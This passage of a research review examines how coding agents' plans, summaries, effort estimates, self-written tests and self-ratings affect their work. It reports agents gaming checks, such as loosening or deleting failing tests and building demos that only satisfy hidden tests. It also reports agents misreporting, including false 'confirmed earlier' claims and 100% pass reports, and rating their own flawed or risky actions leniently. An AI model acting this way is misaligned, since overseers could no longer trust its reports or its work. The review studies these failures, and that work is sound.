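| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
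| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% |

Showing the models the plan made little consistent difference, while enforcing it helped all three. But the harness that enforced the plan could also revise it after each step or divide the task among several workers, so the gain can't be attributed only to following the plan.

Liu and colleagues studied agents whose plans came from the instructions. Two of the four models followed the plan significantly more closely on the bugs they fixed than on those they didn't. GPT-5 mini showed the opposite trend, apparently because it followed the plan more closely on harder bugs, but the difference was not significant. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal of how a run is going, not as something to maximise.

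In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that an agent's own plan changes its work. They switched planning on and off while keeping the tasks and the rest of the harness the same. With planning on, the model wrote a plan at the start, could update it, and received it again at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, planning shortened the median run from 108 turns to 74 for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral Medium 3.5. Most of the turns it removed were checks that the agents would otherwise have made after editing the code.

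One would expect this if agents stop once they have ticked off their list. But Fan and colleagues call the missing checks redundant, and the success rates support this, since they fell by only 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points and neither drop was statistically significant. A plan may instead help an agent keep track of what it has already checked. Separating these explanations would require comparing a plan that lists the checks with one that leaves them out, but Fan and colleagues compared having a plan with having none.

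The planning system that cut some agents' work short kept the weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, working longer. Without a plan, the model gave up after a median of 5 turns and ended 68.6% of its runs without editing anything. With a plan, it worked for a median of 40 turns, and its success rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%.

### When a summary replaces the agent's memory

In long sessions, an agent may lose its plan before carrying it out. When the context window fills up, the harness replaces most of the history with something shorter, usually a summary written by the model. Developers call this compaction.

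*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 200 tasks it had solved in three out of three attempts, this time compacting its history into a summary partway through. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across 12 summarising models, and 68.5% with the best one. When a summary left something out, the agent tended to repeat work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent tended to stop early. The test was harsh because summaries had to be about a tenth of the original length and the agent got no more steps than its earlier successful run had used.

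Under more ordinary conditions, the damage from summarizing an agent's history can be hard to see. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compacting the history earlier or later made no measurable difference to the scores of two models with million-token context windows. Yet on one benchmark, the first summary dropped about a third of the task's rules against cheating. Summaries can also add restrictions that the history does not support. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found these in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's, though the evidence that they changed later behaviour was fragile.

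Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, followed a single plan through compaction. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B was building an extension to clean up text that a user copied from the terminal with the mouse. In its private reasoning, it decided to intercept the program's copy function. Compaction came before the agent had written any of the extension. Afterwards, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the copy function could not be intercepted.

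Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction and changed only how the harness compacted the history. Scorers who did not know which method each run had used then judged whether the agent had kept to its chosen approach.

| Compaction method (Qwen3.8-27B) | Runs that kept the approach |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 |
| Agent's visible messages kept word for word, with a searchable history | 24 of 35 |
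| Shortened digest, with a searchable history | 12 of 35 |
| Summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

In 26 of the 35 model-written summaries, the plan was replaced by its opposite, a flat statement that an extension could not intercept the copy function. Some agents then treated this as their own discovery, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed. An agent can therefore end up following a commitment it never made. It is less clear how much the false statements mattered. With Qwen, the wording of the summary showed no clear link to the outcome, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary. With GPT-6.1 Terra, all 20 summaries presented the investigation as finished, and none of those runs kept the approach. Terra kept it in 14 of 20 runs with the word-for-word method, even without access to the earlier reasoning.

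This is one case, and Woolford designed the method that did best. Still, it comes close to a counterfactual test of a plan, since the task and files stayed the same while the agent's record of its decision changed. But the 15 uncompacted agents also still had all the evidence behind the decision, so they may have kept to the approach because they could see that it would work rather than because they had chosen it.

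## Do an agent's estimates of time and effort limit how much it does?

An agent often estimates how long a task will take. Developers who use coding agents describe plans that allow several weeks for a feature the agent then builds in minutes. A wrong estimate does little harm unless the agent acts on it, but some developers suspect that agents do, and leave work undone because they expect it to take too much time or effort.

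### The claimed mechanism

An agent may do less than it could because it overestimates how long the work will take. Most writing in the training data about how long software takes to build describes human programmers, so a model may learn that a database change takes days and apply that estimate to its own work. If the agent assumes it has less time than that, perhaps a single session, it may postpone or drop something it could have done in minutes.

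Developers have seen agents behave as if their estimates limit how much they do. For example, an agent may finish the first phase of its plan in a few minutes, say the second will take a week or two, and ask whether to continue. It may also decide that restructuring the code properly is out of scope for the session and patch the immediate problem instead.

These are practitioners' observations, and they have other explanations. An agent may stop before a large change because many users want it to ask first. It may also have been going to stop anyway, and use the size of the remaining work as an excuse. Estimates limit how much agents do only if agents overestimate the work and do less of it as a result. Researchers have measured the errors in agents' estimates much better than they have measured whether those errors make agents do less.

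### How wrong are the estimates?

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) first tested agents on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program from a compiled copy and its documentation. They told the agent to print a time estimate in minutes as its first line of output and then do the task. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 estimated 72 and took 17.5.

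Opus 4.8's time estimates were close to its average run time, but probably by coincidence. It and GPT-5.5 both estimated roughly an hour and a half for most programs, and Opus 4.8's runs averaged about that. On its runs of under 25 minutes, Opus 4.8's estimates were as far off as GPT-5.5's for the same tasks.

To separate a general bias from insensitivity to the task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a line on logarithmic scales:

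log(estimate) = α + β log(runtime) + error

A slope (β) of 1 means that estimates grow in proportion to runtime, though they may all be too high, and a slope of 0 means that the model gives much the same estimate for every task. Opus 4.8's slope was 0.24, so when one task took ten times as long as another, the model's estimate for it was typically only 1.7 times as long.

They later tested newer models on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to research projects. This time the agent gave its estimate in one session and did the task in another.

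| Model | Estimate given | Estimate (minutes) | Runtime (minutes) | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | At the start of the run | 99 (mean) | 85 (mean) | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | At the start of the run | 72 (mean) | 17.5 (mean) | 0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | In a separate session | 15 (median) | 13 (median) | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | In a separate session | 15 (median) | 6 (median) | 0.89 |
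| GPT-6 Astra | In a separate session | 15 (median) | 10 (median) | 1.12 |

Most of the newer models' estimates were still too high, but Fable 5.1 and Astra overestimated by average factors of only 1.3 and 1.4. Sol overestimated by a factor of about 3. The much higher slopes don't prove that models have improved, because the tasks changed too. Recognizing that a research project will take longer than an exam question is easier than ranking two programs by how long they will take to rebuild.

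*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found larger errors with older models on tasks lasting 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open-weight models tended to underestimate. On six longer tasks with tools, GPT-5 overestimated every time, by a factor of 5.9 to 26. GPT-4o ran for about ten minutes on four of these tasks and underestimated three of them.

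GPT-5 seemed to judge duration by how hard a task looked. Garikaparthi gave it 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder was faster, and it picked the slower task only twice. This evidence is weak because the two durations differed by less than a second in four of the pairs. But if models do judge this way, they will overestimate how long work takes when it only looks difficult, as they would have to for their estimates to limit how much they do.

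Whether agents estimate their own work in human time is less clear. In an earlier experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a task would take "you" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for the human than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. For rebuilding LuaJIT, an implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable 5 allowed itself 480 minutes and a human 240,000, which is about two years of full-time work. So these models make some allowance for their own speed when asked directly, but they may make none when they write a project plan unprompted, and developers complain about the estimates in those plans.

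### Estimates in tokens

Agents tend to make the opposite error when their budget is in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, instead of minutes. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run, replayed it to the same model up to a given turn, and asked the model how much more of the budget it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The budgets were money, time and storage space in the warehouse, and mainly tokens in the other tasks.

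In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that went on to fail, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

These results don't contradict the findings about minutes, because a model can expect its work to take a long time but few tokens. But the claimed mechanism depends on which estimate the agent compares with its limit. It may quit too soon if it uses minutes, but will probably carry on too long if it uses tokens.

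Lin and colleagues collected the estimates in these experiments after the runs had ended, so the estimates couldn't have influenced the work. They calculated that if the harness had stopped each run at the model's first estimate that it was impossible, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A harness can therefore use an agent's estimates to limit its work, whether or not the agent would do so unprompted.

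### Does the estimate change the work?

On average, GPT-5.5 stopped after about a quarter of the time it had estimated, and its programs passed only 60.5% of the hidden tests. These results rule out the simplest possibility, that an agent keeps working until its estimated time is up.

The developers could still be right that an agent's estimates limit how much it does. An agent that expects the full job to take 72 minutes might settle for a smaller one and finish it in 17.5 minutes. On the other hand, Opus 4.8 gave longer estimates and worked about five times as long. Comparing two models can't settle the question because they differ in many other ways. Comparing one model's performance across tasks doesn't help much either, because harder tasks tend to raise both the estimate and the runtime.

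GPT-5.5 may just tend to stop early, regardless of its estimate. In a later experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put the estimate in a separate turn from the work, and Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes on ProgramBench, almost regardless of the program. But they had also switched from GPT-5.5 to Sol, so the two experiments don't show whether giving an estimate first changes how long an agent works.

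An agent could keep to an estimate, because it can usually tell how much time has passed. When asked afterwards how long a run had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues from the record, the factor rose to 5.38, mostly because of errors on short exam questions. The agent evidently works out the elapsed time from its records and can't judge it reliably without them.

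Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept each task the same but varied how long the user asked the agent to work on it. They used three durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Over that range, Fable 5.1 worked 1.9 times longer, Sol 5.0 times and Astra 12.1 times. A stated duration can thus strongly affect how long some agents run. But because the user set the duration, an agent that complied was following instructions, not a target of its own.

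Agents that ran longer also didn't necessarily do more. For each model, the score was the same at the shortest and longest durations on nearly two-thirds of the tasks, and it rose on only about a quarter. Among 49 Astra runs that used tools and ended on time, the agent was still making progress near the end in 11. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it was sleeping after it appeared to have finished. On one exam question, Fable 5.1 was asked to work for 75 seconds. It had its answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock until the time was up. Stopping early can still lower the score, though. On one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

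None of these studies changed the agent's own estimate and measured the effect on its work. Garikaparthi came closest, by telling GPT-5 that it had overestimated a task by a factor of 4.2. Its later estimates were more accurate, but they were for different tasks, which may explain part of the improvement. The experiment measured only the accuracy of the estimates, not whether the model then attempted more.

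The missing experiment would be easy to run on ProgramBench. The experimenter could set the estimate in the agent's first line to 20 minutes in some runs and 600 in others, and compare how much of the program it built. If agents drop work they expect to take a long time, they should build less after the higher figure. The agent might also take the number as a sign of how simple or complex the program is, so the experimenter should do further runs with the same figures presented as somebody else's guess. For now, there is good evidence that agents' estimates are often wrong but very little that the estimates control how much work they do.

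### Context anxiety

There is better evidence that agents cut work short when they think their context window is nearly full. Anthropic calls this behavior "context anxiety." The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

Soon after Sonnet 4.5's release, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported that the model began summarising its work and making quicker decisions as it neared its token limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even with plenty of room, because it "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*, *Fortune*).

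Cognition then switched on a mode with a million-token window, but capped use at 200,000 tokens, the model's standard window size. The agent had no more usable room than before, but it no longer estimated that it was about to run out, and it stopped taking shortcuts. This comes close to testing whether the estimate caused the shortcuts. But it was an engineering fix, not a controlled experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown, and the new mode may have changed other things about the model.

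The habit didn't make Sonnet 4.5 a poor agent overall. Marcu (2025) reported in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* that the model raised Devin's scores on Cognition's end-to-end evaluations by 12%, although the company had to rethink Devin's design to suit it.

Anthropic dealt with the problem by using context resets, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent from a handoff that records the state of the work and the next steps. Compaction wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent continues with a shortened history and may still act as if it is running out of context. But resets make the harness more complicated, use extra tokens and slow the run down, and the new agent can continue properly only if the handoff contains everything it needs.

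The success of resets is weaker evidence than Cognition's fix about the effect of the agent's belief about its remaining space, because a reset also frees real space. Resets also help with a separate problem, since models tend to lose track of long tasks as the context window fills.

Anthropic found that the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, had largely stopped showing this behaviour, and dropped resets from its harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further and calls the behaviour "gone" and the resets "dead weight". So context anxiety, at least in this form, was a trait of a particular model, and not every agent with a limited window will show it.

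### How a limit differs from a commitment

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a stated limit. They had an open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repair short Python functions, and separately varied whether the harness enforced a token limit and whether the agent knew about it. In some runs, they replaced the sentence about the budget with an unrelated placebo of similar length. The table shows the results for the main set of 136 tasks, with a limit of 1,532 tokens.

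| Limit enforced? | Added sentence | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% |
| No | States the limit | 76.5% |
| Yes | None | 53.5% |
| Yes | Unrelated | 60.7% |
| Yes | States the limit | 57.9% |

Enforcing the limit caused most of the drop in performance. Agents told about the limit seemed to do better than agents given no extra sentence, but agents given the unrelated sentence did slightly better still. The difference between the two sentences could be due to chance (2.8 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −0.7 to 6.2). With a tighter limit, agents told about it did 4.2 points worse than those given the unrelated sentence. They may have rushed, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

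When the harness didn't enforce the token budget, stating it did not make the agent give up. In 121 of 544 such runs, the agent carried on until it reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, about 26 times the stated budget. This is limited evidence against context anxiety because the agent had little opportunity to stop early. The harness kept asking for another attempt until the program passed its tests or the run hit some limit. The agent also had no running count of the tokens it had used in those runs.

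Even when an agent does cut its work short because it thinks its context window is nearly full, it is acting on a belief about a limit it didn't choose, not on a commitment. If the belief is right, it is sensible to finish the most important part and report the rest as undone. In context anxiety the belief is mistaken, and better information can correct it. A plan is different because the agent makes it and can revise it at any time.

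An agent's estimate is a prediction about its own work, so it can be mistaken, but the agent can also make it come true by cutting the task down or stretching it out. The estimate is a self-set target only when the agent does this. An agent that drops work because it sincerely expects it to take a week is instead making a bad decision based on a mistaken estimate.

These cases call for different tests. Suppose an agent has found all 12 callers of a function but stops after updating eight. If it stopped because it thought its context window was full, showing it that it has plenty of room should make it continue. If it expected the last four to take a week, correcting that estimate should be enough. But if it stopped because its plan listed eight, only changing the plan should make it continue. Sonnet 4.5 went back to working normally once it seemed to have more room, so by this standard it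 was responding to a limit it believed in.

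## What happens when an agent writes the test it then has to pass?

An agent may never revisit an estimate, but it can rerun a test and get a clear result each time. In a typical coding session, the agent reads the request, writes code and tests for it, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails. Once the tests pass, it usually reports that the work is done. The code and the tests are based on the same reading of the request, so a misreading can end up in both, and the tests will still pass.

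### Why so many wrong programs pass

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes this loop in symbols. S is the written specification and P is the program. Each test in a suite T is a pair (x, o), where x is the input or series of actions given to the program and o is the check for whether the program responded correctly. acc_T(P) means that P passes every test in T. The agent forms its own interpretation Ŝ of the specification and writes both P and its own suite T_b from Ŝ. It then revises its work until P passes T_b and any visible tests, T_v, that came with the task.

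Suppose a user wants a program that checks sign-up forms against ten rules. If each rule either works or doesn't, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, and only the one in which all ten work meets the specification. An agent that writes tests for only four of the rules will accept any combination in which those four work. There are 2^6 = 64 of these, and 63 are wrong. In real software, wrong programs that pass outnumber correct ones by far more, because a test suite can try only a small part of the possible inputs.

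Now suppose the agent implements the four rules it tests and one more. It scores 100% on its own tests and 50% on a held-out suite with one test per rule. The fifth rule works, but none of the agent's own tests would fail if a later edit broke it.

Sion and April define the evaluation gap as

Δ_eval = Pr[acc_Tv(P)] − Pr[acc_Th(P)]

This is the probability that an agent's program passes the visible tests, T_v, minus the probability that it passes T_h, a hidden suite based on the same specification. Replacing T_v with T_b gives the equivalent gap for tests the agent wrote itself. The formula counts a suite as passed only if the program passes every test in it. The sign-up program passed every test the agent wrote but not every hidden test, so it contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to the average, not 0.5.

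An agent can write a correct program even when its own tests are incomplete. In Sion and April's own experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services five times each from precise specifications, and all 15 programs passed the hidden tests. But when the researchers ran the agent's tests on versions of the services with one planted fault each, the tests missed about 15% of the faults. For example, one service used a key to stop a repeated payment request from charging twice. The agent correctly tied the key to the user rather than the login session, but it never tested this, so a version that got this wrong still passed its tests. Weak tests do no immediate harm if the program is correct, but they give the user little evidence that it is.

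### What a passing self-test tells the user

On harder work, agents make more mistakes and their own tests are poor evidence of success. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 73 features to build, each in 2 to 10 stages based on the histories of real projects. At each stage, the agent extended its own earlier code. Hidden tests checked the result, but the agent never learned whether it had passed. The table shows how often a stage passed the hidden tests for its new behaviour.

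| Stages | Passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Agent's last test run passed | 52.7% |
| Agent's last test run failed | 45.2% |
| Previous stage had failed | 22.6% |
| Previous stage had failed, agent's last test run passed | 24.5% |
| Agent's checks exercised every stated criterion | 54.9% |
| Agent's checks exercised only some criteria | 42.1% |

Agents ended 73.8% of stages on a passing test run, so the evaluation gap on their own tests was about 23 percentage points. A passing run was weak evidence of success. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, those whose last run passed did only 5 points better than those whose last run failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, success rates were almost identical after a passing run (68.6%) and a failing one (68.1%). These figures cover the last test command of any kind, so some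 runs may have used the project's existing tests rather than tests the agent wrote.

After a failed stage, a passing self-test was almost no evidence of success: the success rate rose only from 22.6% to 24.5% when the agent's own test passed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Its tests rarely rechecked earlier stages, so it was testing new code that was built on broken code.

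Testing every stated criterion helped modestly, with an advantage of about 12 points when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage. Agents still failed the hidden tests in 45% of the stages where they covered every criterion, and 62% of those failures followed an earlier failure that the agent had missed. A test that covers a criterion may also be wrong, because the agent may expect the wrong answer.

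Some of this false confidence comes from tests that the agent didn't write. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines 300 requests that agents failed. In 184 of them, the agent's last test run had passed and the agent claimed success. That run used the project's existing suite in 93 cases, and the agent's own script or a narrower selection of tests in the other 91.

### Do agents stop because their tests pass?

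A test is a self-set target only if passing it leads the agent to leave the task unfinished. Evidence is mixed on whether passing a test makes agents stop. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and recovered the agent's code changes after each command, which let them see what agents did after a test run first passed. The tests were mostly the project's own.

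After first passing a test, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, mostly to rerun tests, write new test scripts and clean up. In 80% to 87% of these runs with a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, it then submitted the code unchanged since that first pass. The model revised its code after a pass more often in another harness, SWE-agent, so this behavior depends partly on the software around the model.

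Agents also sometimes stop while their tests are still failing, instead of working until they pass. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents ended 367 stages on a failing test run. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before it started, but it had checked this against the original code in only 23.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed the prompt to encourage or discourage writing test files and ran agents on the same 500 bug reports. With encouragement, GPT-5.2 wrote tests for 466 tasks on which it had previously written none, but the number of tasks it solved stayed at 359. When discouraged from writing tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

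Discouraging agents from writing tests didn't raise their scores, which suggests that self-written tests don't often make agents stop too soon. However, the tests may have cut some runs short and helped the agent find bugs in others, so the two effects could have offset each other. When discouraged from writing tests, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, but rerunning a model can produce such changes by itself. Agents in both conditions could still run the project's existing tests.

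Many of the test files could not have shown the agent when to stop. An assertion compares a result with an expected value and fails if they differ. A print statement only displays the result, so the agent has to judge it. All five models that wrote enough tests to analyse used more prints than assertions. On solved tasks where it wrote tests, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions.

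### Changing the test while the task stays the same

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the tests available to the agent. They used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agent had to rebuild a React data table in Angular (both are toolkits for web interfaces). The researchers told it to produce a library of reusable components, not a one-off demonstration.

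Ma and colleagues had 222 hidden tests that operated the table in a browser through a demo page. In one condition, the agent had no access to the tests and had to decide how to check its work. In the other two, it could run the tests and see which passed, but could not read their code. The prompt for one of these two conditions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and the other prompt dropped that warning along with some guidance on how to work. Each model did three runs per condition. The researchers then checked whether the demo page really used the library for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

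| External tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library for at least one feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 148 to 189 | 0 of 6 |
| Available, with the warning | 161 to 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Available, without the warning | 221 to 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without the external tests, the agents built real libraries but left them unfinished. They checked their work with unit tests, which test small pieces of code separately and couldn't check most of the interactive behaviour. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". Its library lacked 33 of the 222 behaviours. Like the agent with the sign-up form, each of these agents decided for itself when to stop. But they all wrote unit tests, so the comparison can't show whether those tests led them to stop early.

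With the external tests, most runs scored almost perfectly, but in seven of the 12 runs the demo page contained its own copy of at least one feature, and the library's version was missing or unused. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in one GPT-5.5 run, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run whose demo used the library. Another GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines that passed 221 tests.

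Some agents described what they were doing. For example, GPT-5.5 planned in one run to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In the run that scored 161, GPT-5.5 never ran the available tests and built a real but unfinished library, like those in the first condition.

The tests an agent used clearly affected what it built. But the researchers supplied these tests, so the agents were working to an outside target rather than their own commitments. The agents also stopped writing their own unit tests once they had the external ones. If someone else's test can draw agents away from a task, their own tests probably sometimes can too, but 18 runs of one task aren't enough to establish this.

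### Fixing the test instead of the work

An agent that controls the test can also get a pass by changing it. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a system in which several agents write and run tests for a business web application and repair the ones that fail. One test required a value to equal 5. On the fourth repair attempt, the system replaced that requirement with a check that accepts any non-zero number and many other values. The test could then pass even when the application had the wrong value.

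In a separate group of tests, the system repeatedly failed to repair one that involved navigating between pages. On the seventh attempt it deleted the test without saying so. The final report listed the group as completed, with a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. The coding agent in the Transluce study did much the same with its failing integration test. In both cases the user wanted the tests as part of the work, so deleting one removed some of that work.

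By its own measure, the system repaired seven of ten groups of tests. Lee puts the figure at five, excluding the group with the weakened check and the group with the deletion. The system's only feedback was whether a test passed, and it had no separate statement of what the test was for, so it could not distinguish a repair from a loosened check. Changing a test is sometimes right. If the application has changed and the correct value is now 6, the new test should require 6 rather than accept any number. These are two incidents in one system, and Lee alone classified the results, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

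### A misreading, a weak test or an easy one?

An agent's tests can pass on unfinished work for different reasons. In the sign-up example, the agent may have misread the request and concluded that five of the ten rules were for business accounts, which it thought the user didn't want. It may have understood all ten rules, believed its code handled them, and tested four that seemed representative. Or it may have known some of the rules were hard and tested only what would pass. In each case it scores 100% on its own tests and 50% on the held-out ones.

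Misreadings and other honest errors explain many of the failures in Wang and colleagues' study. They examined 239 stages in which the agent covered every criterion and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones, with no failure in the stage before. Faulty logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures. In another 24.3%, the agent missed a case or built only part of the feature. The hidden tests seem to have been fair, because in a sample of 60 stages, the first expectation that the agent's code failed always had a basis in the specifications or the existing code. However, the analysis includes only stages in which the agent covered every criterion, so it leaves out the agents most likely to have avoided the hard criteria.

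Agents also write weak tests when they have nothing to gain from them. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked models to program engineering simulations and, as a separate exercise, to write tests for such programs. A good test had to accept a correct program and reject several faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer, with 87.1% of its programs correct, but only 49.9% of its tests were good, even though it had no code of its own to get through them and so no reason to prefer easy ones. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote fewer correct programs (54.1%) but more good tests (74.3%). Writing a program and writing a test that would expose a mistake in it are evidently different skills.

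Hamdi and colleagues also examined 249 runs in which agents tested and revised their code but still submitted a wrong program. Model judges found that the tests covered too little in 73.1% of these runs. In 70.3%, agents relied on generic consistency checks that many wrong programs would also pass, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the program. A run could have more than one fault. The judges did not assess why agents wrote the tests as they did, so some weak tests may have been deliberate.

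More tests don't help if the agent builds the same assumption into all of them. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls this "confirmatory self-testing". In that study, the model Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a program to check other programs' work. The model assumed that a missing optional setting should count as empty, although the documentation gave a default value. Every test that was supposed to pass included the setting, so none could reveal the mistake. An agent can do this in good faith because it has already ruled out the case it needs to test.

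The best account of agents choosing tests because they are easy comes from a practitioner, Fu, whose *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents encountered while training and evaluating large models. In its reasoning, the agent guesses which tests an evaluator will probably run. It then writes a couple of easy ones and stops as soon as they pass, leaving edge cases untested and the real requirement unmet. Fu reports a similar pattern in office work, where the agent guesses roughly what the user expects and, after very few steps, hands over something that barely meets those expectations.

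The agent does just enough to satisfy the grader it imagines, which makes this behaviour an example of reward seeking. Fu argues that it isn't ordinary reward hacking, because the agent doesn't tamper with the scoring, hard-code expected answers or exploit any other loophole. The agent's test stands in for one it expects from somebody else, so the test is only partly a target the agent set for itself. Fu gives no counts to show how common the behaviour is, although in a Google DeepMind experiment an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write trivial tests.

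How the agent responds to correction should depend on the cause. If it misread the request, telling it that business accounts are included should make it add the missing rules and test them. If it wrote weak tests in good faith, pointing out which rules it hasn't tested should be enough. An agent that avoided those rules because they were hard already knows they are missing, so neither correction should change its behavior much unless it takes the message as a sign that somebody will check.

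Some agents stop even though their own tests have found a problem. In at least 43 of the 300 failed requests in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the agent had seen a test listed by name in its own test results, the test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it, and the agent's work then failed that test in the final grading. A stronger test would not have helped these agents.

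## Does having committed to something change what a model judges and does next?

An agent that reports success while one of its tests is failing may be judging the work leniently because it is its own. Experimenters can check this by presenting the same work to a model once as its own and once as someone else's, then comparing its verdicts. They can also vary whether a model has already made a choice and see what it does next. Few of these experiments involve long coding sessions, but they come closest to the counterfactual test because they change the commitment or its apparent author while keeping the task the same.

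### How models rate their own code

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real bugs and rate their correctness on a ten-point scale. The patch appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, in the model's own previous turn, or in the same response as the rating.

They then ran the project's tests and scored the ratings by AUROC, which here is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a broken one.

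| Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| User's turn, new conversation | 0.99 |
| Model's previous turn | 0.92 |
| Same response as the rating | 0.89 |

Given one working patch and one broken one, the model ranks them wrongly about 1% of the time in a new conversation, but 8% or 11% of the time when the patches appear as its own work. Most of the change came from the model rating broken patches higher when they appeared as its own. A coding agent normally reviews its code in the same conversation where it wrote it, so it usually works under the less reliable conditions.

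In Khullar and colleagues' tests on code, inflated ratings mostly required both a patch that the model had written and a conversation that presented it that way. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even with the patches in Claude's own turns. When models rated each other's patches as well as their own, ratings rose most for their own. Models could recognize their own mistakes, since they rated the same patches accurately in a new conversation. In some other settings, such as judging risky actions on a computer, the bias also appeared with actions the model had not chosen.

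The bias can affect decisions as well as scores. In one setting, comments hidden in the code induced the model to write an insecure patch, and it was then five times more likely to approve the patch when it was presented as the model's own work. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

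Khullar and colleagues varied how much private reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated how harmful some code was, and found that more reasoning did not steadily reduce the bias. It should have if the model had just been answering too quickly. The extra reasoning starts from the same conversation, so the model may keep its favourable view of the patch instead of correcting it. Longer reasoning did weaken the bias in some cases, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like one the model would have produced itself.

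These conversations were short, so the size of the bias in a coding session lasting hours is unknown.

### Implied and stated authorship

A patch in the model's own turn implies that the model wrote it. Khullar and colleagues instead put the patch in the user's turn and varied the stated author. Whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Which turn the patch appeared in mattered much more than the stated author.

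*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200, then rated the sets on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no new text, so they could not recognise their own style.

Without labels, the models did not favour their own sets on average, after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge. This result excludes two models that gave nearly everything the same few scores. Chae and colleagues then chose sets that each judge had rated about equally and labelled them as the judge's own or another model's. Sets labelled as the judge's own received an average rating of about 4.9, compared with 4.5 for sets labelled as another model's, whichever model had made them. All ten models gave higher ratings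 to sets labelled as their own.

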